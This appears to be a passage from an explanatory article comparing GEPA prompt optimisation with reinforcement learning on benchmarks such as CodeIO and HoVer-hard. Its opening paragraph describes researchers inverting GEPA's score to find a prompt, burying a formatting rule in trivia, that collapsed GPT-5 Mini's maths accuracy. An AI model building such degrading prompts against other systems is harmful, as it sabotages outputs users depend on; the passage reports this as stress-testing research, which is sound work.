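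GEPA does depend on its score. When Agrawal and colleagues inverted the score to favour prompts that made the model fail, GEPA found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt surrounded a formatting rule with trivia about honey and dolphins, and the model mostly printed the rule's placeholder instead of an answer. False-reward tests are meant to detect this kind of reversal, which here happened without any change to the weights.

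The method also needs enough calls. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs when limited to 250 calls, but in only 5% of runs with 1,000 calls.

### Longer RL runs

A stronger comparison came in May 2026 from Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. Two of GEPA's authors took part. They used a newer relative of GRPO and ran it for much longer. On CodeIO, which asks for the output of a Python function, RL had used about 280,000 rollouts by the point of comparison, roughly 12 times as many as in the GEPA paper. HoVer-hard is a harder set of claims to check:

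| Method (Qwen3-8B) | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights, original prompt | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA alone | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| RL alone | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA first, then RL with that prompt | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| GEPA and RL in alternation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

With this much training, RL clearly beat prompt optimisation. GEPA's earlier win over RL seems to hold only for small budgets and for systems whose failures a few written rules can fix.

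The fourth row is the most relevant to whether prompts and training do the same job. A good prompt gave the model a head start, but RL reached the same score with or without it. For these tasks, training apparently taught the model whatever the prompt contained, so RL could replace a fixed prompt. The prompt alone couldn't supply what RL added.

Alternating the two did better because the prompt and the weights adapted to each other. In a separate evaluation on HoVer-hard, the weights from the alternating run scored 11.6% with the original prompt, and the base weights scored 10.6% with the evolved prompt. The trained weights and the evolved prompt together scored 21.2%. On maths, nearly all of the gain came from the weights, but the starting model there was poor at following instructions, so this result may not hold for maths in general.

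Prompts can also produce the first successes that RL needs. On a path-finding task that the base model almost never solved, scores stayed near zero for about 250 steps with RL alone. With GEPA added, they began to rise around step 50, because GEPA used written feedback on failed paths to find prompts that let the model solve a few problems. RL could then reinforce those solutions.

### What a conversion proves

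SDPO shows that a context can supply a training signal in the form that RL uses. It doesn't show that the model was doing RL when it read the context, because the construction works for any text. For example, if the teacher's prompt contains "Answer in French", A(z) is positive for French words and negative for English ones. Training on these scores would give a model that answers in French, through an update with the same form as a policy gradient, but that wouldn't mean the model was doing RL when it followed the instruction in the prompt.

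The inference view explains this more simply. The teacher's distribution is the model conditioned on extra text, and training stores an approximation of it in the weights. The evidence also supports the imitation view, which predicts that a model can absorb a prompt's effect without any reward. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on HoVer only to match its own behaviour with an evolved prompt. Rewards had guided the search for that prompt but were not used in this training. The model's score rose above what prompts alone had achieved, then levelled off well below the score from alternating GEPA with RL.

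Prompts and weight updates still differ in practice, even after a successful conversion. A prompt takes up space in every request. The evolved CodeIO prompt grew from four sentences to several hundred words, mostly warnings about particular mistakes. Prompts are also easier to move between models, whereas a developer can't copy a weight update into a different company's model. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But prompts don't transfer perfectly, even between versions of one model. The model from the alternating run dropped from 21.2% to 17.9% on HoVer-hard when given a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the base model.

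Unlike a prompt, a change to the weights stays and can affect later training. A model trained with RL on maths and then on HoVer-hard fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run. A model that had learned maths through alternating prompts and RL did nearly as well on HoVer-hard as one without the earlier maths training.
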